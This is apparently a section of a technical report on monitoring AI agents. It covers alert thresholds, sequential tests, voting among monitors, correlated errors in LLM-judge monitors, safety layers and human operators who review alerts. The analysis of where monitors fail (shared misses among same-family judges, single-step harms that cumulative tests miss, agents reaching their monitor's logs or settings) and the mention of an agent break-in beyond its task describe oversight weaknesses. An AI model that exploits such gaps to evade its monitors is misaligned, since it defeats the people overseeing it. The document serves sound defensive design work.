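The calculation assumes that every spurious handover is equally harmful, however many there are. At the calculated best threshold, the operator would get about 70 alerts per shift. At ten minutes each, they would take 700 minutes, but a shift is only 480 minutes long. Once the operator has no time left, a false alert can delay a real one, so it does far more harm than taking up ten minutes of the operator's time. The calculated threshold is therefore too low for a single operator.

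The best threshold also rises as the base rate falls, because a given score becomes weaker evidence of trouble. If the example agent improved and produced half as many demands, the monitor would miss about 11% of them at the new threshold, up from 7%, but it would miss fewer in total.

### Repeated checks

So far the monitor has judged each run once. Many monitors check every step, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. If the false-alarm probability is 0.1% per step and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a run of 500 steps is

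1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

To keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole run at 2%, the monitor could raise only one false alarm in about 25,000 steps. The chance per run also depends on whether false alarms at different steps are independent. If the same harmless feature, such as an unusual folder name, sets off the monitor at every step of a few runs and at no step of the others, the chance per run is the same as the chance per step, 0.1%. It is highest, at 50%, when no run has more than one false alarm. Designers should therefore measure the false-alarm probability over whole runs, because the probability per step is a poor guide to how often operators will be interrupted.

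Sadhuka and colleagues define the false-alarm rate as the chance that a successful run is ever flagged. Their method aims to flag runs that will end in a wrong answer, using a "verifier", a model that scores each of an agent's actions. At each step, the method calculates how many times more likely the scores so far are in failing runs than in successful ones. If that ratio is exact, the chance that it ever reaches 50 during a successful run is at most 2%, however long the run. Raising the threshold to 100 lowers that limit to 1%.

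In practice nobody knows the exact ratio, so the method estimates it from labelled runs. It then takes a separate set of successful runs, records the highest estimate in each, and sets the threshold above nearly all of these values. To guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 2% with 95% confidence, the method needs at least 149 successful runs, and for 0.1% it needs nearly 3,000. With too few runs, it sets the threshold to infinity and never raises an alert.

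Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six datasets with three agents. It controlled false alarms better and caught more failing runs than triggers that used the verifier's scores directly. On one dataset, stopping unpromising runs early preserved up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while processing 80% as much text. The guarantee covers only false alarms, although users can reverse the method to limit misses instead. The guarantee also holds only for runs like those in the labelled set, so an agent that moves to a new kind of task needs a new labelled set.

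Other sequential tests look for a change partway through. The best known is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It adds up small signs of trouble:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − *k*)

Here x_t is the score at step *t*, in standard deviations above the average for sound steps, and *k* is an allowance subtracted at each step. During normal operation, the allowance keeps returning the sum to zero. When the scores stay high, the sum grows until it reaches a limit and the trigger fires.

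Suppose a problem raises the average score by one standard deviation, and the allowance is half of that. By a standard approximation, a limit of 5 gives one false alarm in about 940 steps and detects the problem after about 10 steps. Raising the limit to 6 reduces false alarms to one in about 2,600 steps but delays detection to about 12 steps. A trigger that tested each score separately, with the same false alarm rate as the limit of 5, would take about 52 steps on average to detect the same problem.

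Whether a delay of ten steps is acceptable depends on the deadline. In the earlier example of an agent that copies a database in five minutes, ten steps of 20 seconds each would use 200 of the 300 seconds. Stopping the system takes another 30, which leaves the operator 70 seconds. CUSUM is also poorly suited to harm done in a single step. If one command scored four standard deviations above average, a trigger that judged each score separately would fire at once, but the sum would reach only 3.5, short of the limit of 5. A designer worried about both slow leaks and sudden deletions needs both kinds of trigger.

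Even with a single threshold, earlier alerts tend to mean more false ones. Jones describes this trade-off for collision warnings in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*. An earlier warning gives the driver more time and so a better chance of avoiding the hazard, but it is also more likely to be unnecessary, either because of sensor error or because a real hazard goes away, for instance when the car ahead turns off. A better sensor would fix only the warnings caused by sensor error.

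### Operating points from two 2026 studies

Monitors whose performance has been measured can be much weaker than the invented one. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) builds a monitor from records of what AI agents did. It sorts each step into a type of activity, such as searching or editing, and maps which activities follow which. One version of the monitor flags a run when its "cycle rate", a measure of how much the agent loops, exceeds a threshold.

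The researchers simulated this monitor on recorded runs of SWE-agent, a system that tries to fix software problems. The dataset has 2,000 runs, and 84.3% of the runs in the monitoring test failed. In the table below, the share of successful runs flagged is calculated from the published figures and that failure rate.

| Cycle-rate threshold | Failing runs missed | Successful runs flagged | Alerts that were real | Average time of alert |
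|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 14.8% | about 72% | 86.4% | 39% of the way through |
| 0.842 | 34.7% | about 37% | 90.5% | 47% |
| 0.917 | 61.1% | about 10% | 95.6% | 63% |
| 0.957 | 88.7% | 0% | 100% | 59% |

At the strictest threshold, the monitor raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures. Cho and colleagues suggest this setting for automatic resets and the loosest one for alerting a person. An operator would learn very little from alerts at the loosest setting, which flags about 83% of runs. It caught 85.2% of failures, and 86.4% of its alerts were correct. Because 84.3% of runs fail, flagging every run would catch every failure with almost the same share of correct alerts.

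Common failures make a weak monitor look precise, which is the base-rate effect in reverse. If the monitor had the same error rates but only 0.5% of runs were demands, fewer than 1% of its alerts at the loosest threshold would be real. Its d′ is about 0.5 to 1 at the three looser thresholds, compared with 3.3 for the invented monitor.

The zero in the table is also uncertain, because the researchers held out only a fifth of the runs for testing, which would include about 63 successful ones. Zero false alarms in 63 runs is compatible with a true false-alarm probability of up to about 4.6%. On airline customer service, a version with an added rule did somewhat better than flagging everything, but it did no better on another set of coding runs and slightly worse on retail customer service. In all of these tests, a "failure" is any unsuccessful run, dangerous or not, so the error rates for real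 demands could be quite different.

*BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on ordinary driving. The benchmark contains 162 hours of recordings from 150 drivers using driver-assistance systems, during which control returned to the driver 1,793 times. Drivers started more than nine in ten of these takeovers. The monitors had to predict takeovers up to three seconds ahead, and the main test used drivers not in the training data.

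At one false alarm per driving hour, the best monitor detected 28% of takeovers, or about 61 of the 217 in the test. It raised about 16 false alarms, so most of its alerts were correct even though it missed most takeovers. Loosening the threshold to allow four times as many false alarms, from half to two per hour, raised detection only from 27% to 30%. Requiring three seconds of warning cut detection to 12%.

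Most of that performance came from the brake, accelerator and steering signals, because a driver who is taking over usually touches one of these controls before the assistance switches off. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues removed those signals and allowed only data from at least one second before the driver acted. At one false alarm per hour, the monitors detected at most 2% of takeovers. Larger models and up to a minute of earlier data did not help much, which suggests that the recordings lacked the necessary information. If so, designers would need different sensors, such as eye tracking, rather than a different threshold.

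The benchmark also records when drivers took control, which isn't always when they needed to. A driver may take over just to leave the motorway. If a driver fails to take over in a dangerous moment, the benchmark would count an alert at that moment as a false alarm. The overall figure also combines kinds of takeover that the monitor caught at very different rates. At the threshold used for that comparison, it caught 79% of cases in which only the steering assistance switched off, but 30% of those in which steering and speed control switched off together, suddenly leaving the driver to handle the whole car.

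## What changes when several monitors share the decision?

When several monitors watch the same AI system, the trigger needs a rule for combining their signals. That rule determines whether an extra monitor reduces missed handovers, spurious ones or both. An extra monitor helps less the more often it makes the same mistakes as the others, and shared mistakes are a particular problem for monitors that use similar language models.

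### How protection engineers count errors

Chemical plants and nuclear reactors have protection systems that shut down a process when it becomes dangerous. A typical system has sensors, a computer that applies the trigger, and valves that close to stop the process. Engineers measure its misses by the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the miss probability of the whole chain. They measure its unneeded shutdowns by the spurious trip rate, usually given per year.

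International standards divide PFD into four safety integrity levels (SILs). At SIL 1, a system fails on between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 demands. Each further level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 allows at most 1 failure in 10,000 demands. The specification for the example agent allows the chain to miss 15% of demands, which is too many even for SIL 1.

The standards define no scale for spurious trips. Some engineers have proposed "spurious trip levels", which also rise in factors of ten and have no upper limit. Each company would choose a level according to what an unneeded shutdown costs it. However, IEC 61511, the standard for the process industries, does require designers to state a maximum spurious trip rate for each safety function (Ye, 2020, *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*). It gives no formula for calculating the rate, and Ye finds that safety engineers often ignore the requirement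 and concentrate on PFD.

Part of the reason is that the broader standard IEC 61508 classes a fault that causes a spurious trip as a "safe failure", since the plant normally ends up in a safe state. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, give the counterexample of an airbag that inflates while someone is driving. They also warn that restarting a plant carries its own dangers. Ye adds that operators may lose trust in a function that trips too often and bypass it, in which case it misses every demand.

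### Voting rules

Suppose the example agent has two or three monitors instead of one. Each misses a demand with probability *m* = 0.1 and flags a sound run with probability *f* = 0.02, and we assume for now that their errors are independent.

If the trigger fires when either of two monitors alerts, it misses a demand only when both monitors miss it. It avoids a false alarm only when neither monitor flags the run:

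misses: *m*² = 0.01
false alarms: 1 − (1 − *f*)² ≈ 0.040

If both monitors have to alert, one miss is enough to lose the demand, but a false alarm takes two mistakes:

misses: 1 − (1 − *m*)² = 0.19
false alarms: *f*² = 0.0004

With three monitors, the trigger can fire when at least two of them alert. It then makes an error only if two or three monitors are wrong about the same run. There are three ways for exactly two to be wrong, so

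misses: 3*m*²(1 − *m*) + *m*³ = 0.028
false alarms: 3*f*²(1 − *f*) + *f*³ ≈ 0.0012

For the example agent, with 10 demands and 1,990 sound runs per shift, the rules compare as follows.

| Trigger fires when | Demands missed per shift | False alerts per shift | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only monitor alerts | 1.0 | 40 | 18% |
| Either of two alerts | 0.1 | 79 | 11% |
| Both of two alert | 1.9 | 0.8 | 91% |
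| Two of three alert | 0.3 | 2.4 | 80% |

The either-of-two rule catches almost every demand, but its 89 alerts would take the operator about 890 minutes, which is longer than the 480-minute shift. The two-of-three rule has lower rates of both errors than the single monitor, which no change of threshold can achieve. It also meets both of the specification's error limits, which the single monitor could not. The operator and shutdown mechanism would then need to handle only about 87% of the demands that reach them (0.85 ÷ 0.972).

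A majority vote reduces misses only if each monitor catches more than half of demands. The loop-detecting monitor that Cho and colleagues tested missed 61% of failing runs at one of its thresholds. Three independent monitors with that miss probability would miss 66% under the two-of-three rule.

### Why hardware formulas do not fit learned monitors

Protection engineers usually start from the rate at which parts break. A broken sensor may show no sign of its fault until someone tests it. If hidden failures occur at a rate of λ per year and technicians test the sensor every *T* years, a failure stays hidden for half the interval on average. The sensor is therefore out of action for about λ*T*/2 of the time, and this is its PFD. Let *s* be the rate at which one sensor trips spuriously, and *r* the time it takes to repair. For rare and independent failures, Ye's formulas give:

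| Arrangement | Probability of failure on demand | Spurious trip rate |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | λ*T*/2 | *s* |
| Either of two | (λ*T*)²/3 | 2*s* |
| Both of two | λ*T* | 2*s*²*r* |
| Two of three | (λ*T*)² | 6*s*²*r* |

For the either-of-two arrangement, multiplying the two sensors' separate PFDs would give (λ*T*)²/4, which is too low. The formula assumes that technicians test both sensors at the same time, so both are most likely to be broken just before a test. Even if the sensors fail independently, they are broken together more often than the product suggests, because the chance of being broken rises for both at the same times.

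These formulas describe a part that works until it breaks and then stays broken until someone repairs it. A learned monitor can miss a demand with nothing broken, because some inputs lead it to the wrong output. Testing the monitor weekly instead of monthly would not prevent these misses, because there is no broken part to find. The failure rate and test interval still apply to the computer that runs the monitor, but not to these misses.

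According to *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, safety arguments traditionally rely on proving that a system behaves deterministically. Developers build AI with methods very different from those safety standards recommend, so they need other arguments. But the voting arithmetic and the engineers' treatment of shared failures still work for learned monitors if designers measure *m* and *f* directly.

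### Shared mistakes

In a common-cause failure, several safeguards fail together for one shared reason. Engineers often model this with a beta factor, β, the share of each component's failures that affect all the components at once. For the either-of-two rule,

P(both miss) ≈ β*m* + [(1 − β)*m*]²

If a fifth of misses are shared, the trigger misses 0.02 + 0.08² ≈ 0.026, or 2.6%, of demands instead of 1%. Adding more monitors with the same shared failures could not bring this below 2%. The two-of-three rule would miss 3.8% instead of 2.8%.

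Shared failures can also dominate in hardware. Suppose a sensor has a 2% chance per year of a hidden failure, and technicians test it annually. If failures are independent, two such sensors have a PFD of about 0.013% under the either-of-two rule. If 10% of failures are shared, the PFD rises to 0.11%. The two-of-three rule is then almost as good, at 0.13%, and causes far fewer spurious trips. Suppose each sensor trips spuriously once in ten years and takes a day to repair, and 10% of these failures are also shared. The either-of-two rule then causes a spurious trip about every five years, and the two-of-three rule about once a century.

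False alarms need their own beta factor because their causes can differ from those of misses. Lundteigen and Rausand cite a stuck actuator, which can stop a valve from closing but cannot make it close early. They also mention a fire detector that reacts to reflected sunlight. Two detectors facing the same reflection would probably both trip, so requiring both to agree would not prevent the false alarm. If the example monitors shared a fifth of their false alarms, requiring both to alert would flag about 0.43% of sound runs, roughly ten times as many as with independent errors.

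Monitors can fail together because they use the same data feed or follow the same mistaken specification. But they can also do so without sharing anything, if some demands are harder to detect than others. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain how this undermines the simple multiplication of miss probabilities. Suppose a tenth of demands are hard, and each of two monitors misses 55% of the hard ones and 5% of the rest. Each monitor then misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent on any given demand, they both miss

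0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² ≈ 3.3%

of demands, not 1%. In general,

P(both miss) = *m*_A × *m*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where θ is a monitor's chance of missing a particular demand. The covariance term measures how far the two monitors have trouble with the same demands, and Littlewood and Rushby warn that assessors can rarely estimate it.

The usual remedy for shared failures is to combine monitors that work in different ways. In *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment*, a study of digital control systems in nuclear plants, Bao, Shorthill and colleagues (2022) call this the primary means of preventing common-cause failures. They also warn that it adds complexity, which can introduce new errors, and may not remove every shared cause.

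### How often language models fail together

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap among monitors that check an AI agent's actions before they run. The test used 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which a monitor should block. One monitor was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in an action's text. The others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of monitors | Missed by each alone | Missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both |
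|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

When one of the two judges missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. Yang calculated that two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.6 independent monitors, depending on the pair, while the rules plus a judge were worth 1.8 to 2.1. These figures count an action as caught if the monitor referred it to a person. Counting such referrals as misses reversed five of the study's conclusions, but the gap between the two kinds of pair remained.

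If two monitors for the example agent overlapped as much as these judges, the either-of-two rule would miss about 5% of demands and, if false alarms were independent, flag 4% of sound runs. But a single monitor would miss only 5.7% of demands if its threshold were lowered until it also flagged 4% of sound runs, so the second monitor would add almost nothing. The second monitor would help more if the two also shared false alarms, because the pair would then flag fewer sound runs.

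A monitor's accuracy on its own is also a poor guide to what it adds to a group. In Yang's test, an extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule set's misses from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals as misses, but the extra pack caught nothing that the groups of three judges had let through.

The results for rules may be too favourable, because developers had used most of the test actions to tune or extend the rules. The rules missed 52.9% of a separate set of actions they were not designed for. On another group's data, where every monitor missed most cases, the overlap between the rules' misses and the judges' was about halfway between the level expected by chance and complete overlap. The tests also included no attackers that adapted to the monitors. Yang could not establish why the judges failed on the same cases. Differences in difficulty between cases explained 32% to 62% of that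 overlap, depending on the method.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one dataset, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another it was 42%, compared with 13%. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even from different companies, so better models may not solve the problem of shared errors.

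This is less direct evidence about monitors than Yang's. Two monitors that can only answer "alert" or "no alert" always agree when both are wrong, so the relevant measure is how often they are wrong on the same case. But Kim and colleagues also found that a model judging other models overrates those less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. The effect was often stronger for models from the same company. A company that uses one of its models to monitor another may therefore miss errors that both models make.

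Shared errors also weaken majority votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. A trigger that fires when any one of 15 monitors alerts could catch failures that most monitors miss, but if each monitor independently flagged 2% of sound runs, the trigger would flag 26% of those runs.

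*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. This correlation doesn't translate directly into shared misses, because an event nobody could have foreseen produces an error in every forecast, however differently the models work.

Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that monitors fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that companies train on overlapping public data and may build on the same base models, and recommends measuring the overlap again after every model update. Designers may not know when an update happens. In 50 of 112 batches, the provider of one of Yang's judges supplied a different version from the one requested. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) suggests assuming that monitors from one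 model family have highly or completely correlated failures unless measurements show otherwise. If two monitors each miss 10% of demands and their failures overlap completely, the pair still misses 10%.

### A monitor that may be perfect

Measuring the overlap takes very many tests when failures are rare. Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem for systems that combine a complex part with a very simple one. Their work grew out of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. The backup does much less and uses no software.

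Nobody could credibly claim that the main system has no faults, but the backup is simple enough that it might have none. Littlewood and Rushby call such a component "possibly perfect". A perfect component in this sense will never fail in the way that matters for safety, however long it operates, even if it departs from some detail of its written requirements. If *p*_A is the probability that the main system fails on a demand and *p*_B is the probability that the backup is not perfect, then

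P(both fail on a demand) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B

The main system and its backup can both fail only if the main system fails and the backup is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does. Whether the backup is perfect doesn't vary between demands, so knowing that it is imperfect doesn't change the probability that the main system will fail on a given demand. It is therefore valid to multiply the probability that the main system fails by the probability that the backup is imperfect, whereas multiplying the miss probabilities of two fallible monitors is usually invalid.

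In practice, assessors have to estimate both probabilities, and a shared mistake, such as a misunderstood safety requirement, could affect both systems. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term, *C*, for common faults:

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × P_A × P_B

Here P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates when there is no common fault. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of 1 in 100,000 for *C*, 1 in 1,000 for P_A and 1 in 100 for P_B plausible for a well-designed system. These values give a limit of about 2 in 100,000. Half of it comes from *C*, so even a backup that was certain to be perfect would only halve the limit.

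A single failure in testing disproves the claim of perfection, so *p*_B becomes 1 and the bound is no better than the main system alone. Yang's rules are simple, but they missed 13.4% of the actions they should have blocked, so the bound does not help with them. A better candidate is a check that blocks every write outside the folders listed in the agent's task, because engineers might be able to prove that it works. They have no comparable way to prove that a language model will never miss a dangerous action.

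Littlewood and Rushby also analyse a working system with a separate monitor, which is closer to the case of an AI agent. The system operates continuously, and the monitor can only raise an alarm. They give failure to act and unwanted activation separate limits:

rate of undetected failures ≤ *M*₁ + F_A × P_B1
rate of unwanted alarms ≤ *M*₂ + F_B2 × P_B2

F_A is the rate at which the working system fails, and P_B1 is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss a failure. P_B2 is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could cause unwanted alarms, and F_B2 is the rate of those alarms if it has such a fault. *M*₁ and *M*₂ cover faults in components the system and monitor share, such as a sensor. The total risk is the sum, over both types of error, of the error's rate times the loss it causes.

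A fault that makes the monitor miss failures matters only when the working system fails, but an unwanted alarm can happen at any time. Littlewood and Rushby therefore consider a 1 in 1,000 chance that the monitor has a fault that causes misses good enough. For faults that cause unwanted alarms they suggest 1 in a million, unless the alarms do little harm or tests show that even a faulty monitor would rarely raise them.

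Littlewood and Rushby also describe two aircraft incidents in which the design around the monitor caused the problem. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer could not get its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to avoid false alarms, which would mean that the precaution caused a real alarm to be missed.

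On American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997, an unwanted activation made an emergency worse. The Airbus A300 had stalled and was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. A monitor treated such readings as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, but the condition its designers had chosen couldn't distinguish a data fault from a real emergency, so even a perfectly reliable monitor would have triggered the reset.

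### Can a safety layer make AI errors harmless?

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue that designers often don't need to prove that an AI system is safe. If an independent, conventional safety layer can shut down the plant, an AI error becomes a reliability problem rather than a safety problem, because it may interrupt production but should not hurt anyone.

In the preferred design, an AI system and an older controller can both run the plant. A monitor checks the plant's state and selects one of the two for each control cycle. If the monitor fails to switch in time, the independent safety layer can still shut the plant down.

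Winther and Fredriksen's other design has no independent layer, so the monitor and older controller must keep the plant safe themselves. Designers then have to show that the monitor will transfer control before the plant becomes unsafe, that the older controller can keep it safe from that point, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the older controller fail. Winther and Fredriksen think this design can work if the plant changes slowly enough.

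The argument is strongest where engineers already know a safe state, such as a reactor that has shut down or a railway with every signal at red. But Winther and Fredriksen go too far in saying that safety will be "as before" under the preferred design. The rate of dangerous failures is the rate of demands multiplied by the safety layer's PFD. A layer that fails on 1 in 1,000 demands will fail about once in 1,000 years if the older controller pushes the plant to its limit once a year, but the same layer will fail about once in 100 years if the AI does so ten times a year. The monitor can prevent many of these demands, but its misses then affect safety as well as reliability. Frequent shutdowns also bring more restarts and may tempt staff to bypass the layer.

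The AI system must also be unable to interfere with the safety layer. Engineers can keep a reactor's trip system physically separate from its controller, but a software agent may have access to the settings, logs or accounts that its monitor depends on. The Hugging Face break-in showed that designers cannot assume an agent will stay within its assigned task. At a minimum, the monitor needs its own machine and accounts, and a record of the agent's actions that the agent cannot edit.

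A conventional layer also has to detect danger without AI. Winther and Fredriksen suggest that a car could stay in its lane by following a cable under the road and avoid collisions with radar and simple rules. They concede that AI may sometimes be the only realistic option, as in autonomous driving. For a software agent, a simple rule can block writes outside a folder, but it can't detect when an email reveals a trade secret. If designers use a language model for that check, the safety layer may make the same mistakes as the agent.

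Winther and Fredriksen offer no experiments or failure rates, and they discuss only AI that controls physical systems. It is less clear whether a software agent has a safe state. They also leave out interaction between people and AI, so their argument doesn't cover a safety layer that alerts an operator. The operator would be a further layer with their own error rates.

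## How is the human who receives the handover modelled?

Researchers usually model the operator as a second detector, who sees the monitor's alert, adds other evidence and can also miss problems or raise false alarms. Human reliability analysis, a branch of safety engineering, provides estimates of how often people err and how much one error raises the chance of another. Many of these estimates are decades old and come from nuclear control rooms, so they are a weak guide to how often someone supervising an AI agent will err.

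### The operator as a second stage

In the running example, the monitor flags 90% of demands and 2% of sound runs. Suppose the operator then stops 80% of the flagged demands and 5% of the flagged sound runs. An event tree multiplies the probabilities along each path through these two stages.

| Run | Monitor | Operator | Probability | Runs per shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand (0.005) | Alert (0.90) | Stops it (0.80) | 0.0036 | 7.2 | Demand dealt with |
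| Demand | Alert | Lets it continue (0.20) | 0.0009 | 1.8 | Miss |
| Demand | No alert (0.10) | Not asked | 0.0005 | 1.0 | Miss |
| Sound (0.995) | Alert (0.02) | Stops it (0.05) | 0.0010 | 2.0 | Spurious handover and shutdown |
| Sound | Alert | Lets it continue (0.95) | 0.0189 | 37.8 | Spurious handover only |
| Sound | No alert (0.98) | Not asked | 0.9751 | 1,950.2 | Correctly left running |

Together, the two stages miss 28% of demands, well above the 15% that the specification allows. Each shift still has about 40 spurious handovers, but only about two become spurious shutdowns.

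The tree makes three independence assumptions. It assumes that an operator's mistake on one alert doesn't affect the next, and that the shutdown mechanism works every time, whatever the agent has done. If the designers measured the operator's 80% and 5% rates in a test on all kinds of run, multiplying them by the monitor's rates also assumes that the runs the monitor misclassifies are no harder than others for the operator to judge.

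If the monitor and the operator find the same runs difficult, the chain misses fewer demands but causes more spurious shutdowns. Both must recognise a demand for the run to be stopped, so it helps if they recognise the same ones. Depending on the overlap, the chain could miss 20% to 30% of demands and cause between 0 and 40 spurious shutdowns per shift. The worst case for spurious shutdowns occurs if whatever fooled the monitor, such as an unusual folder name, also fools the operator every time. Designers can avoid this uncertainty by measuring the operator on runs that the monitor has flagged.

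### Where the operator draws the line

An operator has a threshold too. Let *L* be how many times more likely the operator's own evidence is if the run is a demand than if it is sound. With *p* as the probability of a demand before the operator looks, c_S as the cost of ending a sound run and c_M as the cost of a miss, the operator should stop the run when

*L* > [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × (c_S / c_M)

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that an alert changes *p*, so the best operator uses one threshold when the monitor alerts and another when it does not. Suppose a miss is ten times as bad as ending a sound run. (The earlier ratio of 100 compared a miss with an unneeded handover, which does less harm than a shutdown.) After an alert, the odds against a demand are about 4.4 to 1, so the operator should stop the run if *L* exceeds 0.44, even if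 their own evidence points slightly towards a sound run. Without an alert, the odds against a demand are 1,950 to 1, and *L* would have to exceed 195.

The second threshold is about 440 times the first. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, note that this ratio depends only on the monitor's error rates, not on the costs or the operator's skill.

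The example operator's rates of 80% and 5% correspond to a d′ of about 2.5 and a threshold of about 2.7. That threshold would be right if a miss were only 1.6 times as bad as ending a sound run. If a miss is ten times as bad, this operator is too reluctant to stop runs. With the same d′ and the best threshold for that ratio, they would stop 94% of the demands they saw and 18% of the sound runs.

### The best monitor setting for the pair

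Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, used this two-stage model to study aircraft cockpits, automated factories and power plant control rooms. They found that designers usually choose the threshold that gives the automated monitor the best detection and false-alarm rates on its own, which is not the best threshold for the monitor and operator together.

The running example shows why. In the losses below, each spurious shutdown counts as 1 unit and each miss as 10. The "best operator" has the example operator's skill, uses the best threshold, and has evidence independent of the monitor's.

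| Arrangement | Sound runs flagged | Spurious shutdowns per shift | Demands missed per shift | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor stops runs by itself, at its best threshold | 0.5% | 10.3 | 2.2 | 32 |
| Same threshold, best operator reviews alerts | 0.5% | 3.4 | 2.4 | 27 |
| Best threshold for the pair, best operator | 2% | 7.2 | 1.5 | 22 |
| Same threshold, example operator | 2% | 2.0 | 2.8 | 30 |

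A monitor that stops runs by itself has to flag runs sparingly, because every false alarm ends a sound run. When an operator can dismiss false alarms, the monitor can flag four times as many sound runs and catch more demands. But the example operator is reluctant to stop runs, which removes most of this benefit and leaves the pair only slightly better than the monitor alone.

This calculation doesn't count the operator's time. At the 2% threshold, the alerts take more than the whole shift, compared with about 180 minutes at 0.5%, so a shortage of time favours a threshold that produces fewer alerts. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, cite Sorkin and Woods as showing that a person with a monitor may outperform a person alone only if the monitor's false-alarm rate is relatively low. The best threshold therefore depends on the operator and the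 workload.

### How well people combine the evidence

Even a perfect combination often adds little. If an operator with sensitivity d′_H judges every case with the help of a yes-or-no alert from a monitor with sensitivity d′_A, Meyer and Kuchar estimate the best combined sensitivity as

d′ ≈ √(d′_H² + d′_A² − 0.3 d′_H d′_A)

Two detectors with a d′ of 1 each reach about 1.3 together. If the monitor has a d′ of 2 and the person has 1, they reach only 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing. The formula overestimates their combined d′ because it assumes that their evidence is unrelated. In the running example, it gives a combined d′ of about 3.8, compared with 3.3 for the monitor alone, but only if the operator looks at all 2,000 runs.

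Real operators get less than this. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people moved their threshold too little in response to good alerts and responded to worthless ones. Operators who trust a good monitor too little perform much as they would alone. If they trust a poor monitor too much, they perform about as badly as it does.

McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, tested people with an aid whose d′ was 3, close to that of the example monitor. They did poorly and used the aid's judgements much less efficiently than pairs of people used each other's. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. The two better aids improved people's performance, but people used only the 60% aid almost as well as possible, because ignoring it was almost the best strategy.

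Some of these experiments used very simple tasks. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, participants judged whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. An operator with ten minutes to read an agent's log might use an alert better than these participants did. But in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), which used a more realistic task, people fell even further short of the best possible performance than in the abstract tasks.

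### Human error probabilities

Human reliability analysis estimates how often operators make errors without modelling what they perceive. A human error probability is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for them. Analysts start with a basic probability for a type of task and adjust it for performance shaping factors, such as stress, training and the layout of the controls.

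Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011) explain one such method in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*. SPAR-H starts with an error probability of 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out an action. High stress doubles the value, a moderately complex problem doubles it again, and barely enough time multiplies it by ten. A diagnosis under all three conditions would have an error probability of 0.4, but a correction that keeps results below 1 lowers this to about 0.29.

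The best-known source of basic values is the handbook for THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, published a draft for the US nuclear regulator, and the final edition followed in 1983. The final edition includes these values for an operator who fails to respond to a given alarm when several sound close together:

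| Alarms sounding close together | Probability of failing to respond to any given one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.05 |
| 11 to 15 | 0.10 |
| 21 to 40 | 0.20 |
| More than 40 | 0.25 |

The probability is 500 times as high with ten alarms as with one. These values describe trained control-room staff who have procedures for responding to each alarm. They don't fit the example operator well, because that operator's 49 alerts arrive over eight hours and the main difficulty is deciding whether an alert is real.

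The numbers also have a weaker basis than their precision suggests. Swain and Guttmann estimate that an inspector on a daily round has a 10% chance of noticing on the first day that a valve, for example, is in the wrong state. They started with a curve in a 1938 textbook, based on laboratory studies of how well people recognise words they have seen, which puts recognition at 25% after one day. They subtracted 15 percentage points because inspectors expect to find everything normal. Their uncertainty range for the chance of missing the fault is 50% to 99%. They consider the handbook's values adequate for comparing designs within a plant and for rough comparisons between plants.

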